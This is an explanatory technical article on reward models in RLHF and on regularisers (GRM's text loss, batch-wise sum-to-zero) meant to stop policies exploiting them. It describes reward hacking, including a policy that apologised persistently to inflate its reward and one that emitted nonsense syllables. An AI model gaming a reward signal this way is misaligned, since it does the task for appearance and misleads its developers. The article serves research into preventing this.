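# Regularising reward models against exploitation, and why it does not guarantee accuracy on preference pairs

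## What is a reward model, and how can a policy exploit it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, which should be higher the more people would prefer that response. Developers use it in place of human judges because people can compare only a limited number of responses. They train the reward model on a set of human comparisons, then use its scores to train a language model on prompts whose responses no person has judged. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the policy.

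A reward model's score only approximates human preference, and does so unevenly. Optimisation pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including responses that the reward model overrates, which is called exploitation or reward hacking. When it goes far enough, the true quality of the responses falls while their scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimisation. One family of remedies adds a regulariser to the reward model's training, before any policy is optimised against it. A regulariser is a term in the training loss that penalises some property of the network other than its misfit to the data. However, researchers usually judge reward models by how often they put two responses in the right order, and a model that resists exploitation need not do well on this measure. The reason lies in how the model produces the score and which aspects of it the training data determine.

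### From response to score

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. The pretrained network, or backbone, processes the prompt and the response as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and its last layer computes a vector for each token. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard implementation, the reward model keeps only the vector at the final token, which depends on everything before it. This vector is the hidden state, h(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. A small output layer, the reward head, turns it into a number:

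r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

where w is a vector of learned weights and b a learned constant. The reward head has no other access to the text. Two responses with the same hidden state get the same score, however much they differ in quality, and a response whose hidden state lies far along the direction w gets a high score, whatever put it there.

The backbone starts with features learned from predicting text, while the head usually starts from random weights. Preference training then changes both. One can instead freeze the backbone and train only the head, but when Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tried this with a two-billion-parameter model in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, accuracy was clearly worse than when they trained the whole network. The hidden states therefore have to change, and methods that constrain them are attempts to get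 the amount of change right.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Each training example contains a prompt, the response a judge chose and the response the judge rejected. Comparing responses is easier than scoring them. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a judge may be unable to say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still know which of two answers is better.

Turning such choices into a training loss takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The Bradley-Terry model supplies one. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 at p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as p = e^r lets the score r be any number, positive or negative:

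P(1 over 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Dividing top and bottom by e^r₁ gives 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), which is the sigmoid function σ applied to the score gap r₁ − r₂. Training then looks for the network under which the observed choices are most probable. That amounts to minimising, on average over the data,

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the chosen response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.3, the gap is 1.2, the model's probability of the observed choice is σ(1.2), or about 0.77, and the loss is −log 0.77, or about 0.26. If the scores were swapped, the gap would be −1.2, the probability 0.23 and the loss 1.46. Equal scores give a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.77 for the misordered pair and 0.23 for the correctly ordered one. Because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, training continues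 to widen the gap even in pairs that the model already orders correctly.

Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap at 1.2 and the loss at 0.26. Zhao states this as a proposition: for any function c of the prompt alone, the scores r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) imply exactly the same preference probabilities, because c(x) cancels in the subtraction. The comparisons therefore do not set a zero point for the scores. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another does not mean that the first answer is better, and no score by itself means that an answer is good. Doubling both scores, however, widens the gap from 1.2 to 2.4 and lowers the loss to 0.09, without changing which response scores higher.

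### Pairwise preference error

Reward models are usually tested on how they order pairs of responses. The pairwise preference error is the probability that the reward model orders two responses differently from the true preference, for pairs drawn from a stated distribution. Pairwise accuracy is one minus this error. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, define the error formally for two responses drawn independently from the reference policy, which is the language model before optimisation. A reversed order counts as an error of 1, and a tie in one ranking but not the other counts as one half. They prefer this measure to the squared difference between learned and true scores partly because stretching all the scores does not change it, and partly because nobody observes true numerical scores.

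A reward model's accuracy is defined on a stated distribution of pairs, and an accuracy figure means little without it. Yang and colleagues trained one model with a frozen backbone and one in full, both on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, and tested them on three sets of pairs. On held-out Unified-Feedback pairs, the frozen model reached 63.8% and the fully trained one 72.1%. On pairs from MT-Bench, a set of human judgements on chatbot answers, the figures were 69.5% and 71.2%. The benefit of full training was therefore about eight points on Unified-Feedback but less than two on MT-Bench.

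Whoever builds the preference pairs also decides how hard they are. Zhao points out that if every rejected response is obviously bad, a reward model may learn about format and refusals but little about subtle truthfulness. For exploitation, a bigger problem is that test pairs consist of responses collected in advance. They rarely include responses that the reference policy almost never produces, so such a response adds almost nothing to the measured error, even if the reward model ranks it far too high.

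### Two ways to optimise a policy

Optimisation finds such responses. Its simplest form is best-of-N, which draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. No weights change, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from the reference policy's.

The standard measure of that difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average, over responses from the new distribution, of the log of how much more probable each one has become. For best-of-N it has a closed form:

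KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The derivation of the formula ignores ties. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, it has density N·u^(N−1), since the other N − 1 draws must all fall below it. The divergence is the average log of this density, which is log N + (N − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/N for the best of N draws, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. It is 0.64 for N = 4, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The formula depends only on N, so the divergence is the same whether the reward model is worthless or perfect.

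The other common method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy's weights. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more probable, with a limit on the size of each step. To keep the policy from drifting too far, developers usually subtract a penalty, so that the quantity to maximise is

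average r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

Zhao proves that the ideal solution multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. PPO only approximates this solution, since nobody can list all possible responses, but the formula shows what the penalty does. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1.2, the higher-scoring one ends up about 11 times as likely as the other with β = 0.5, and about 160,000 times as likely with β = 0.1. The effect is the same whether the 1.2 reflects better quality or an error of the reward model. A constant added to every score for a prompt again cancels, this time in the rescaling, but doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β.

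### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold reward

It is hard to measure whether true quality falls under this kind of pressure, because that would take fresh human judgements at every stage of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, the gold reward, as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-N or PPO, and recorded the gold score along the way. The policy never had access to the gold model. Later work,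 including that of Yang and colleagues, uses the same design.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. Gao and colleagues found that simple curves fit the gold score well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for positive constants fitted to each proxy, the gold score relative to the starting policy follows

best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)
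reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. Beyond that point, the optimised responses are worse than those of the original policy. The researchers chose this form using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results when they tested it at values up to N = 60,000, a divergence of about 10.

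Larger proxies did better. The coefficient b, which governs the decline, shrank smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. More data also helped, although proxies of every size stayed close to chance below about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. In these runs, the KL penalty acted much like early stopping and gave no extra gold reward at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found what they call weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of how they reached that loss.

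Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses outside the range of the training data, where a regularity that the proxy learned no longer holds. Their example is length. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may reward length itself, and optimisation will push the policy to lengths at which the extra words add nothing. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for high noise, so each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of gold on average. This holds at every level, so the gold score would keep rising.

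The gold model is itself a reward model, built much like the proxies, so it may share some of their errors, and the experiment would miss these. Users of the design accept this weakness. The experiment also cannot detect differences between what human labels record and what people want. The researchers judged their models, which were of the GPT-3 generation, too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically. However, the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same rise and fall in practical training runs, where the training reward looks healthy while separate evaluations peak and then decline.

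### Apologies, and other exploited patterns

A policy can exploit a reward model with something as simple as an apology. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. During reinforcement learning, the policy apologised persistently and collected inflated rewards, and the training run collapsed. Such responses are adversarial, meaning that their true quality is low but the reward model gives them a high score. The paper presents this case as a single illustration, without measurements, so it isn't evidence of how often exploitation happens. The paper also doesn't trace how the reward model learned to favour apologies. One plausible explanation is that chosen responses in the training pairs apologised more often than rejected ones. The Bradley-Terry loss rewards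 any feature that separates the two, whether or not it was the reason for the choice. Policies are also known to exploit length, markdown formatting, emojis and particular strings of words.

In the same work, the researchers also compared a policy's hidden states for exploiting and normal responses. For each of 100 prompts, they picked out by hand eight exploiting and eight normal responses from the policy during training. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploiting responses and 0.75 among normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups, so exploiting responses seem to occupy a separate region. These hidden states came from the policy rather than the reward model, so the finding does not necessarily apply to reward models, but it makes it more plausible that a constraint on hidden states could single out exploiting responses.

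### Where to intervene

A developer who wants less exploitation can change the preference data, the training of the reward model or the optimisation of the policy. Developers can collect better or fresher comparisons, for instance by having people judge the current policy's responses at intervals and training a new reward model on the results. This addresses the source of the problem but requires more human labour. Changes to policy optimisation leave the reward model's faults in place but limit how far the policy can exploit them, through a KL penalty, an earlier stop or a modified best-of-N rule. Some methods fall into more than one of these categories. Huang and colleagues, for example, keep updating the reward model while the policy trains.

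Regularising a reward model changes its training loss to a weighted sum of the Bradley-Terry loss and a regulariser, with a regularisation weight that sets how much the regulariser counts. The preference pairs and the algorithm that later optimises the policy stay the same. Yang and colleagues argue that this approach can be studied separately from improvements in policy optimisation, and that it takes less compute than the older remedy of training several reward models and combining their scores. A developer who uses it accepts a looser fit to the preference pairs, which are the only direct evidence of human preference in the procedure, in return for better behaviour on responses that those pairs do not cover.

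## How does preserving text generation constrain a reward model's hidden states?

A pretrained language model predicts text through an output layer, the language-model head, which turns the last hidden state at each token into a probability for every possible next token. Developers who build a reward model usually replace this layer with a reward head, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes this as the standard design. The Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), which Yang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, keeps both heads and gives them the same hidden states. The reward head learns from the Bradley-Terry loss while the language-model head continues learning to predict text. If preference training removes information needed to predict text from the hidden states, the text loss rises and its gradient counteracts the change.

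Yang and colleagues give two reasons for this design. They argue that a new reward head can damage what the backbone learned in pretraining, and they derive a text loss as the penalty for leaving a reward model open to an adversarial policy.

### How a random head distorts pretrained features

The reward head starts from random weights, so its errors early in training have little to do with the quality of the hidden states. Gradient descent corrects these errors by changing the head and the backbone at once. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) shows why training both together can hurt a model's performance on unfamiliar inputs.

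A toy case close to one of theirs shows the mechanism. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained network computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, which already equals the correct output. The head multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 0 and should be 1. In every training example, x₂ is 0. If only v can change, it rises to 1 and the model is right for all inputs. If everything can change, v and b₁ grow until their product is 1, while b₂ gets no gradient and stays at 1. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps b₁² − v² constant, here at 1, so training ends at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The model now fits the training data perfectly, but when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is not, it returns 79% of the correct value.

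Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks trained with a squared loss. When the pretrained features are good, the error on directions that the training data do not cover stays above a positive bound throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid it. The bound is larger when the head's starting weights are further from the right ones.

They also tested the idea on image classifiers with ten shifts between training and test data, such as training on satellite images of North America and testing on Africa and Europe. Training the whole network gave an average accuracy of 85.1% on familiar images and 59.3% on shifted ones. Training only the head gave 82.9% and 66.2%. The best results, 85.7% and 68.9%, came from training the head first and then the whole network, so that the second stage did not start with random weights in the head. Measurements of the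 features fit the theory, though the effect was modest for animal photographs. Fine-tuning moved the features of familiar animal images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted ones by 0.0167.

None of this work involved language models or preference pairs. Yang and colleagues found some sign of the same effect in reward models trained on only 8,000 pairs. On one unfamiliar test set, full training scored 65.1% and a frozen backbone scored 68.8%. Full training's disadvantage disappeared with more data, so distortion is a better argument for regularising when preference data are scarce. GRM also uses a different remedy from Kumar and colleagues. Its reward head still starts from random weights, and the text loss limits the damage throughout training.

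### Training against an adversarial policy

The derivation starts from the policy that will later exploit the reward model. Yang and colleagues consider training the reward model's parameters θ to minimise

Bradley-Terry loss(θ) + γ · max over π of J(θ, π)

where γ sets the strength of the penalty and J(θ, π) is the KL-penalised reward that a policy π maximises in reinforcement learning, with β as the weight of the KL term.

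The maximum is the best value any policy could obtain from this reward model. A reward model that overrates some reachable response has a high maximum, so it is penalised even if no preference pair contains that response.

A minimisation with a maximisation inside it would be expensive, since each training step would need a freshly optimised policy. The KL term removes this difficulty because the best policy has the closed form given earlier:

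π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and the rescaling factor Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) − β · log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = β · log Z(x)

The left side is the reward for a response minus its KL penalty under the best policy. The right side does not depend on y, so this difference is the same for every response. The maximum of J is therefore β · log Z(x), averaged over prompts.

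The penalty can constrain scores that the preference pairs leave free, as an example in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows. There are three possible responses, a, b and c, with true qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy produces them with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the only training pair prefers a to b. Suppose a reward model scores a at 1.5 and b at 0.3. Its Bradley-Terry loss is 0.26, whatever score it gives to c. With β = 1 and a score of 5 for c, the best policy produces c 85% of the time, and its value is 1.36 above the score of a. If the score of c is 0, the best policy produces c only 4% of the time, and its value is 0.50 below the score of a. Minimising the penalty therefore lowers the score of c, although the training pair contains no information about c.

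### Why a baseline is needed

The example measured the policy's value relative to the score of a. The penalty needs some such baseline because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount. Otherwise, training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by lowering all the scores together, without making the reward model any harder to exploit.

Liu and colleagues solve this by subtracting the average score of responses from a baseline policy, so that a shift common to all responses cancels. Yang and colleagues instead adopt an assumption from *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) that responses from a fixed "calibration policy" have an average score of zero under the reward model. GRM's training does not enforce this condition, but the assumption is not very restrictive, since adding a constant to all the scores makes it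 true. A recent textbook treatment, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), defines value relative to the calibration policy, so a shift that depends only on the prompt does not affect the result.

Either route turns the penalty into a loss on text. The equation for β · log Z(x) holds for every response, so one can average its left side over responses from the baseline. Once their average score has been subtracted or set to zero, what remains is

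−β · average log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from the baseline

The reference policy is fixed, so its term is a constant that training can ignore. If the baseline responses are the chosen responses in the preference data, the penalty becomes −β · log π*(chosen|x) plus a constant. This is a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, the usual loss for teaching a language model to reproduce given responses. In the example, −log π*(a) is 2.16 when c scores 5 and 0.30 when c scores 0. The best policy can give the chosen response a high probability only if no other response scores high enough to draw that probability away.

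Liu and colleagues require that the preference data cover the baseline, and the chosen responses meet this requirement because they are part of the data. Overrated responses from outside the data would make a poor baseline, since subtracting the baseline would then encourage high scores for them.

### Where the DPO term comes from

The derivation in Yang and colleagues also produces a second text loss, taken from direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] as the score of a response and puts that score into the Bradley-Terry loss. This works because, by the rearranged formula for π*, the reward equals that score plus β · log Z(x), which is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels.

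To obtain the DPO term, Yang and colleagues split the Bradley-Terry loss into two parts with weights 1 − α and α, leave one part as it is, and rewrite the other in terms of π*. The result is

(1 − α) · Bradley-Terry loss + α · DPO loss(π*) + γβ · SFT loss(π*)

Yang and colleagues then let the weights of the two text losses vary freely. Before that step, the DPO term is a fraction of the original preference loss in different notation, so only the SFT term protects against the adversarial policy. They suggest that this may explain why SFT worked better in their experiments.

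Liu and colleagues used nearly the same mathematics for another purpose, to train a policy directly. They began with the policy that does best against the least favourable plausible reward model, and showed that the maximisation and minimisation can be swapped under certain conditions. Their method, regularised preference optimisation, combines DPO with an SFT loss on the chosen responses. In their three-response example, the DPO loss alone is minimised once b has probability zero, even if half of the remaining probability goes to c. Adding the SFT loss moves all of the probability to a. Their theorem concerns the true reward that the trained policy earns, not how accurately a reward model orders pairs.

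In regularised preference optimisation, the policy's log-probabilities are the scores, so when the SFT loss raises the probability of a chosen response, it also changes the implied reward. The penalty therefore acts directly on the quantity that needs correcting, which is not the case in GRM.

### Where GRM leaves its derivation

In the derivation, the reward function completely determines π*, so lowering the score of c raises the probability of a. Yang and colleagues replace π* with the output of the language-model head, which has its own parameters. They describe this as relaxing the relationship between the reward and the policy.

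The relaxation is large because the text loss does not contain the reward head's weights w, so its gradient with respect to w is zero. In the three-response example, the reward head could score c at 5 or at 0 without changing the text loss, as long as the hidden states stayed the same. Likewise, if the hidden states record whether a response contains an apology, the text loss does not prevent w from giving apologies a high weight. The derived penalty would act on such errors directly.

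GRM constrains the backbone by requiring its hidden states to keep enough information for the language-model head to predict the next token. The hidden states can still change, particularly because the language-model head can adapt to them, and they may gain features useful for judging quality. The text loss uses the hidden states before each response token, whereas the reward head computes the score from the hidden state at the final token, after the last prediction. The text loss therefore affects the scored state only indirectly, through the weights that all positions share.

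Yang and colleagues do write down a version that keeps the original penalty. It adds to the Bradley-Terry loss

−γ · average r(x, chosen) + γβ · average log Z(x)

and needs no language-model head. They rejected it because log Z(x) requires a sum over the responses that the reference policy might produce. Sampling offers no easy way out, because a rare response with an extreme score can dominate Z(x) and yet be missing from any sample of affordable size. A simplified version that they tested drops Z(x) and only raises the scores of chosen responses. It brought little benefit, which is unsurprising, since Z(x) was the part that lowered the scores of overrated responses.

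### The loss in practice

The loss that GRM actually minimises is

(1 − α) · Bradley-Terry loss + α · text loss

where α is the regularisation weight, 0.01 by default. Yang and colleagues tested three text losses, each averaged over the preference data. Here π is the policy defined by the language-model head, and β is 0.1:

- DPO: −log σ(β · log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])
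- DPO without a reference: −log σ(β · log[π(chosen) / π(rejected)])
- SFT: −log σ(β · log π(chosen))

The DPO version needs a copy of the original model in memory to compute π_ref. The version without a reference and the SFT version don't need this copy, and the SFT version also ignores the rejected response.

The sigmoid in the SFT loss is unusual, and Yang and colleagues included it mainly to keep the three losses on a similar scale. It makes little difference for responses of ordinary length. If a response has 100 tokens and the model gives each a log-probability of −1, then log π(chosen) is −100 and β · log π(chosen) is −10. The loss is almost exactly 10, a tenth of the ordinary SFT loss. With α = 0.01, it adds 0.10 to the total, compared with 0.69 for the Bradley-Terry loss of a model that gives both responses the same score. The SFT loss therefore matters more than its small weight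 suggests. When Yang and colleagues used the ordinary SFT loss with a weight of 0.001, which gives nearly the same penalty, the accuracies were similar.

This arithmetic suggests another reason SFT might outperform DPO. A DPO loss shrinks once the language-model head separates chosen from rejected responses. The probability of a long response never comes close to one, so the SFT loss keeps acting on the backbone until training ends.

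Before GRM (2024), *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) described a reward-model loss with an added language-modelling term on the preferred response. This is close to GRM's SFT version, without the adversarial argument. Two other 2024 papers use similar designs. *Would I Lie To You?* attaches a reward head to a language model and regularises training so that the model still generates good text. *HAF-RM* (Liu, Shen and colleagues) supervises token probabilities alongside the reward score.

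*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a failed attempt at OpenAI to use one network as both reward model and policy. OpenAI had at most 60,000 comparisons for the reward model but 2 million episodes for the policy, and could not train the network on both without overfitting the comparisons. GRM avoids this imbalance because it uses the same preference pairs for both losses, and its language-model head never has to act as the policy.

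### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pairs

For their main comparison, Yang and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on either 400,000 or 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. They made two passes over the data with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the network's original weights fixed. They tested the models on held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback and on two unfamiliar datasets, MT-Bench and HHH-Alignment, the second of which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The baseline used only the Bradley-Terry loss, and the ensemble averaged the scores of three baseline models.

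| Pairwise accuracy (%) | Unified-Feedback, 400K | HHH-Alignment, 400K | MT-Bench, 400K | Unified-Feedback, 40K | HHH-Alignment, 40K | MT-Bench, 40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Ensemble | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| GRM, DPO | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| GRM, DPO without reference | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.0 | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
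| GRM, SFT | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

With 400,000 pairs, the SFT version gained 1.1 points on familiar pairs, 6.4 on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, the gains were 2.7, 8.4 and 3.9 points. On both unfamiliar tests, GRM trained on 40,000 pairs beat the baseline trained on 400,000. The gains were larger on unfamiliar data and when preference data were scarce, as expected from the distortion argument.

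The ensemble was stronger than the baseline and, with 400,000 pairs, had the best MT-Bench score of all, but it requires training three models. Training one 2B model on 40,000 pairs took about 30 GPU hours, and training one 7B model took about 94.

The models in the table differ in their reward heads as well as in the text loss. The baseline has a linear head, while GRM by default has a two-layer head with 1,024 units between the layers. Yang and colleagues also tested GRM with a linear head on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. In models trained from Gemma 2B on 400,000 pairs, this version with the SFT loss averaged 71.5%, compared with 68.2% for the baseline. With Mistral 7B, a larger open model, the figures were 79.5% and 76.3%. The larger head therefore cannot account for the improvement on this benchmark.

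About three quarters of the Mistral gain came from reasoning pairs, on which accuracy rose from 69.5% to 79.2%, while safety accuracy fell from 86.7% to 86.3%. With only 40,000 training pairs, the average rose from 68.2% to 78.3%, again mostly because of reasoning. Reasoning scores varied widely between methods, though. Label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions but doesn't constrain the hidden states, raised reasoning accuracy with the same 40,000 pairs from the baseline's 57.9% to 79.7%, close to GRM's 82.5%. With Gemma, however, label smoothing scored below the baseline on reasoning.

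For the largest model in the study, Yang and colleagues trained all 8 billion weights of Llama 3 8B Instruct for one pass over a large open preference dataset. They compared the resulting GRM with an existing reward model built from the same base model and data. GRM averaged 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for the existing model and 85.9% for GPT-4 judging the pairs directly. The biggest gain over the existing model was again in reasoning, from 86.4% to 92.3%.

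### Preserved features or adversarial training?

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the chosen responses in the text loss with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text from web pages, books and scientific papers. This helps to separate the two arguments for GRM. The adversarial derivation leads to an SFT loss on chosen responses because they provide the baseline, whereas the distortion argument implies that any text that exercises the pretrained features should help to preserve them.

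With 400,000 examples, the version that used pretraining text reached 73.0% on Unified-Feedback, 79.2% on HHH-Alignment and 74.3% on MT-Bench, almost the same as GRM with chosen responses. The pretraining text contained no information about which responses people prefer, and the derivation gives no reason for using it. The DPO versions were also about as good at this data size, although in the derivation their text loss does nothing to counter the adversarial policy. Feature preservation explains these results better than adversarial training does.

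With 40,000 examples, the source of the text mattered more. On HHH-Alignment, the version with pretraining text scored 74.5%, about halfway between the baseline (70.3%) and GRM with chosen responses (78.7%). The remaining gain could come from the adversarial effect. A simpler possibility, which Yang and colleagues also raise, is that text from the preference data matches the prompts and responses the reward model has to judge, so learning to predict it adapts the hidden states to the task.

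### Optimising a policy against GRM

Better accuracy on collected pairs does not show that a reward model resists exploitation, so Yang and colleagues also optimised policies against it. They followed the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7B reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback as the gold model. The gold model labelled 20,000 pairs, and the researchers used these to train proxies from Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. The policy was Gemma 2B throughout.

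In the best-of-N test, the researchers drew up to 405 responses for each of 1,000 held-out prompts, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 5. The proxy scores rose for all methods. The gold scores of some baselines levelled off or fell once the divergence passed 4, at roughly 150 responses per prompt, while GRM's kept rising. With the Mistral proxies, GRM reached an average gold score of about 1.5 and the baseline about 0.5, both starting from zero. The gold score has no natural unit, so the shapes of the curves are more informative than the ratio between the scores. GRM's gold score might still peak at a higher divergence, since the test stopped well short of the roughly 10 that Gao and colleagues reached.

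PPO optimised harder against the reward models. Yang and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty to zero, so only PPO's limit on the size of each step restrained the policy. The baselines' gold scores started to fall early in training while their proxy scores kept rising. With GRM, both scores rose together over one pass through 20,000 training examples.

Exploitation was visible in the policies' responses to a question about how to fly a simple kite. The policy trained against the lowest of an ensemble's three scores produced a long string of repeated nonsense syllables. The policy trained with a margin added to the preference loss declined to give specific instructions and recommended asking a local park. The GRM policy and the policy trained against the ensemble's average score both gave usable instructions.

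To check the final policies without relying on the gold model, the researchers asked GPT-4o to compare them on 100 prompts. With Gemma reward models, GPT-4o preferred the GRM policy on 68 prompts and the baseline policy on 27, and called 5 ties. With Mistral reward models, the numbers were 73, 21 and 6. A split of 68 to 27 is very unlikely to be chance, although GPT-4o may have biases of its own.

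The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 25% of the training pairs. Earlier work that they cite estimates that 20% to 30% of human preference data is wrong. Overoptimisation became more severe for most methods, but GRM's gold score still rose above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards. Random swaps are a mild kind of error in one respect, because they leave the correct order in the majority and a model that does not memorise individual pairs can still recover it. When judges consistently favour long or flattering answers, their errors share a bias, which a text loss on the chosen responses would reproduce.

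The gold model is another reason for caution, because it came from a Mistral 7B Instruct model, as did the 7B proxies, and was trained on the same preference collection that supplied the proxies' prompts and responses. A regulariser that preserves a proxy's pretrained features might make its mistakes more like those of a gold model with similar features, which would raise the gold score without improving the responses. The GPT-4o comparison and the results with Gemma proxies make it unlikely that this explains the regulariser's whole advantage. Yang and colleagues could not afford to repeat the experiments with human labels, and they lacked the computing resources to test reward models above 10 billion parameters.

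## What other limits on hidden states have been tried?

GRM keeps hidden states useful for predicting text, but it does not limit how long these vectors grow or how much information about a response they contain. Other researchers have worked on these two properties. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, attribute overoptimisation to hidden states whose lengths vary too much. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, attribute it to reward models that learn response features unrelated to preference.

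### Length and direction

A linear reward head multiplies the hidden state by its weight vector w. Leaving out the constant b, the score is the product of three numbers:

r(x, y) = ‖w‖ · ‖h(x, y)‖ · cos ψ

Here ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the norms (lengths) of w and h, and ψ is the angle between them. Training can therefore widen a score gap by lengthening w or by lengthening or rotating the hidden states.

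Hong and colleagues found that ‖w‖ hardly changes. The usual random initialisation gives it an expected length of one, and it stayed close to one after training in four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The gradient explains why. For a single pair, the gradient with respect to w has length

σ(−gap) · ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖

At the start of training, the two hidden states lie close together, so the second factor is small. By the time they have moved apart, the model orders most pairs correctly by a wide margin, so the first factor is small. The Bradley-Terry loss therefore widens gaps mainly by changing the hidden states. Over one pass through the data, the average distance between chosen and rejected hidden states rose steadily. The distance also varied more between pairs, and a growing number of pairs lay very far apart.

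Ordinary classifiers have a similar problem. They can keep lowering their training loss by enlarging their outputs, which makes them overconfident. Hong and colleagues propose, by analogy, that excessive variation in ‖h‖ is a major cause of overoptimisation.

### Holding the average score at zero

Their remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR). It takes the average score of all the responses in a training batch, chosen and rejected, and penalises its square:

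loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · (average score in the batch)²

The regularisation weight λ was 0.001 in most of the experiments, with 128 pairs in a batch.

The penalty is computed only from scores, but its gradient reaches the hidden states through the head. For a batch of n pairs, the gradient with respect to each hidden state is w times the average score, divided by n. If the average is positive, training pushes every hidden state backwards along w by the same amount, which shrinks the component along w that they share.

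Scores can average zero and still be extreme. If a batch has scores of 3 and 1 in one pair and −1 and −3 in the other, the average is zero, and it stays zero when all four scores are multiplied by ten. The gap and midpoint of a pair determine its two scores. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gaps, so it leaves the midpoints open, while the BSR term depends only on the midpoints. Averaged over random batches, the BSR term equals the squared mean of the midpoints plus their variance divided by n. It therefore keeps the overall level of the scores near zero and, much more weakly, pulls the levels for different prompts together. It does not directly oppose the growth of the gaps.

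Hong and colleagues describe a stronger mechanism for BSR, with a gradient proportional to each response's own score, which would push outliers hardest. That is the gradient of the average squared score, but the loss they define is the square of the average score. Penalising the average squared score would limit the gap between the chosen and rejected scores as well as their midpoint. The published loss and gradient cannot both describe what ran in the experiments. Under either formula, BSR acts on the score, and during training it is applied only to the chosen and rejected responses in the preference data, never to an adversarial response that a policy has found.

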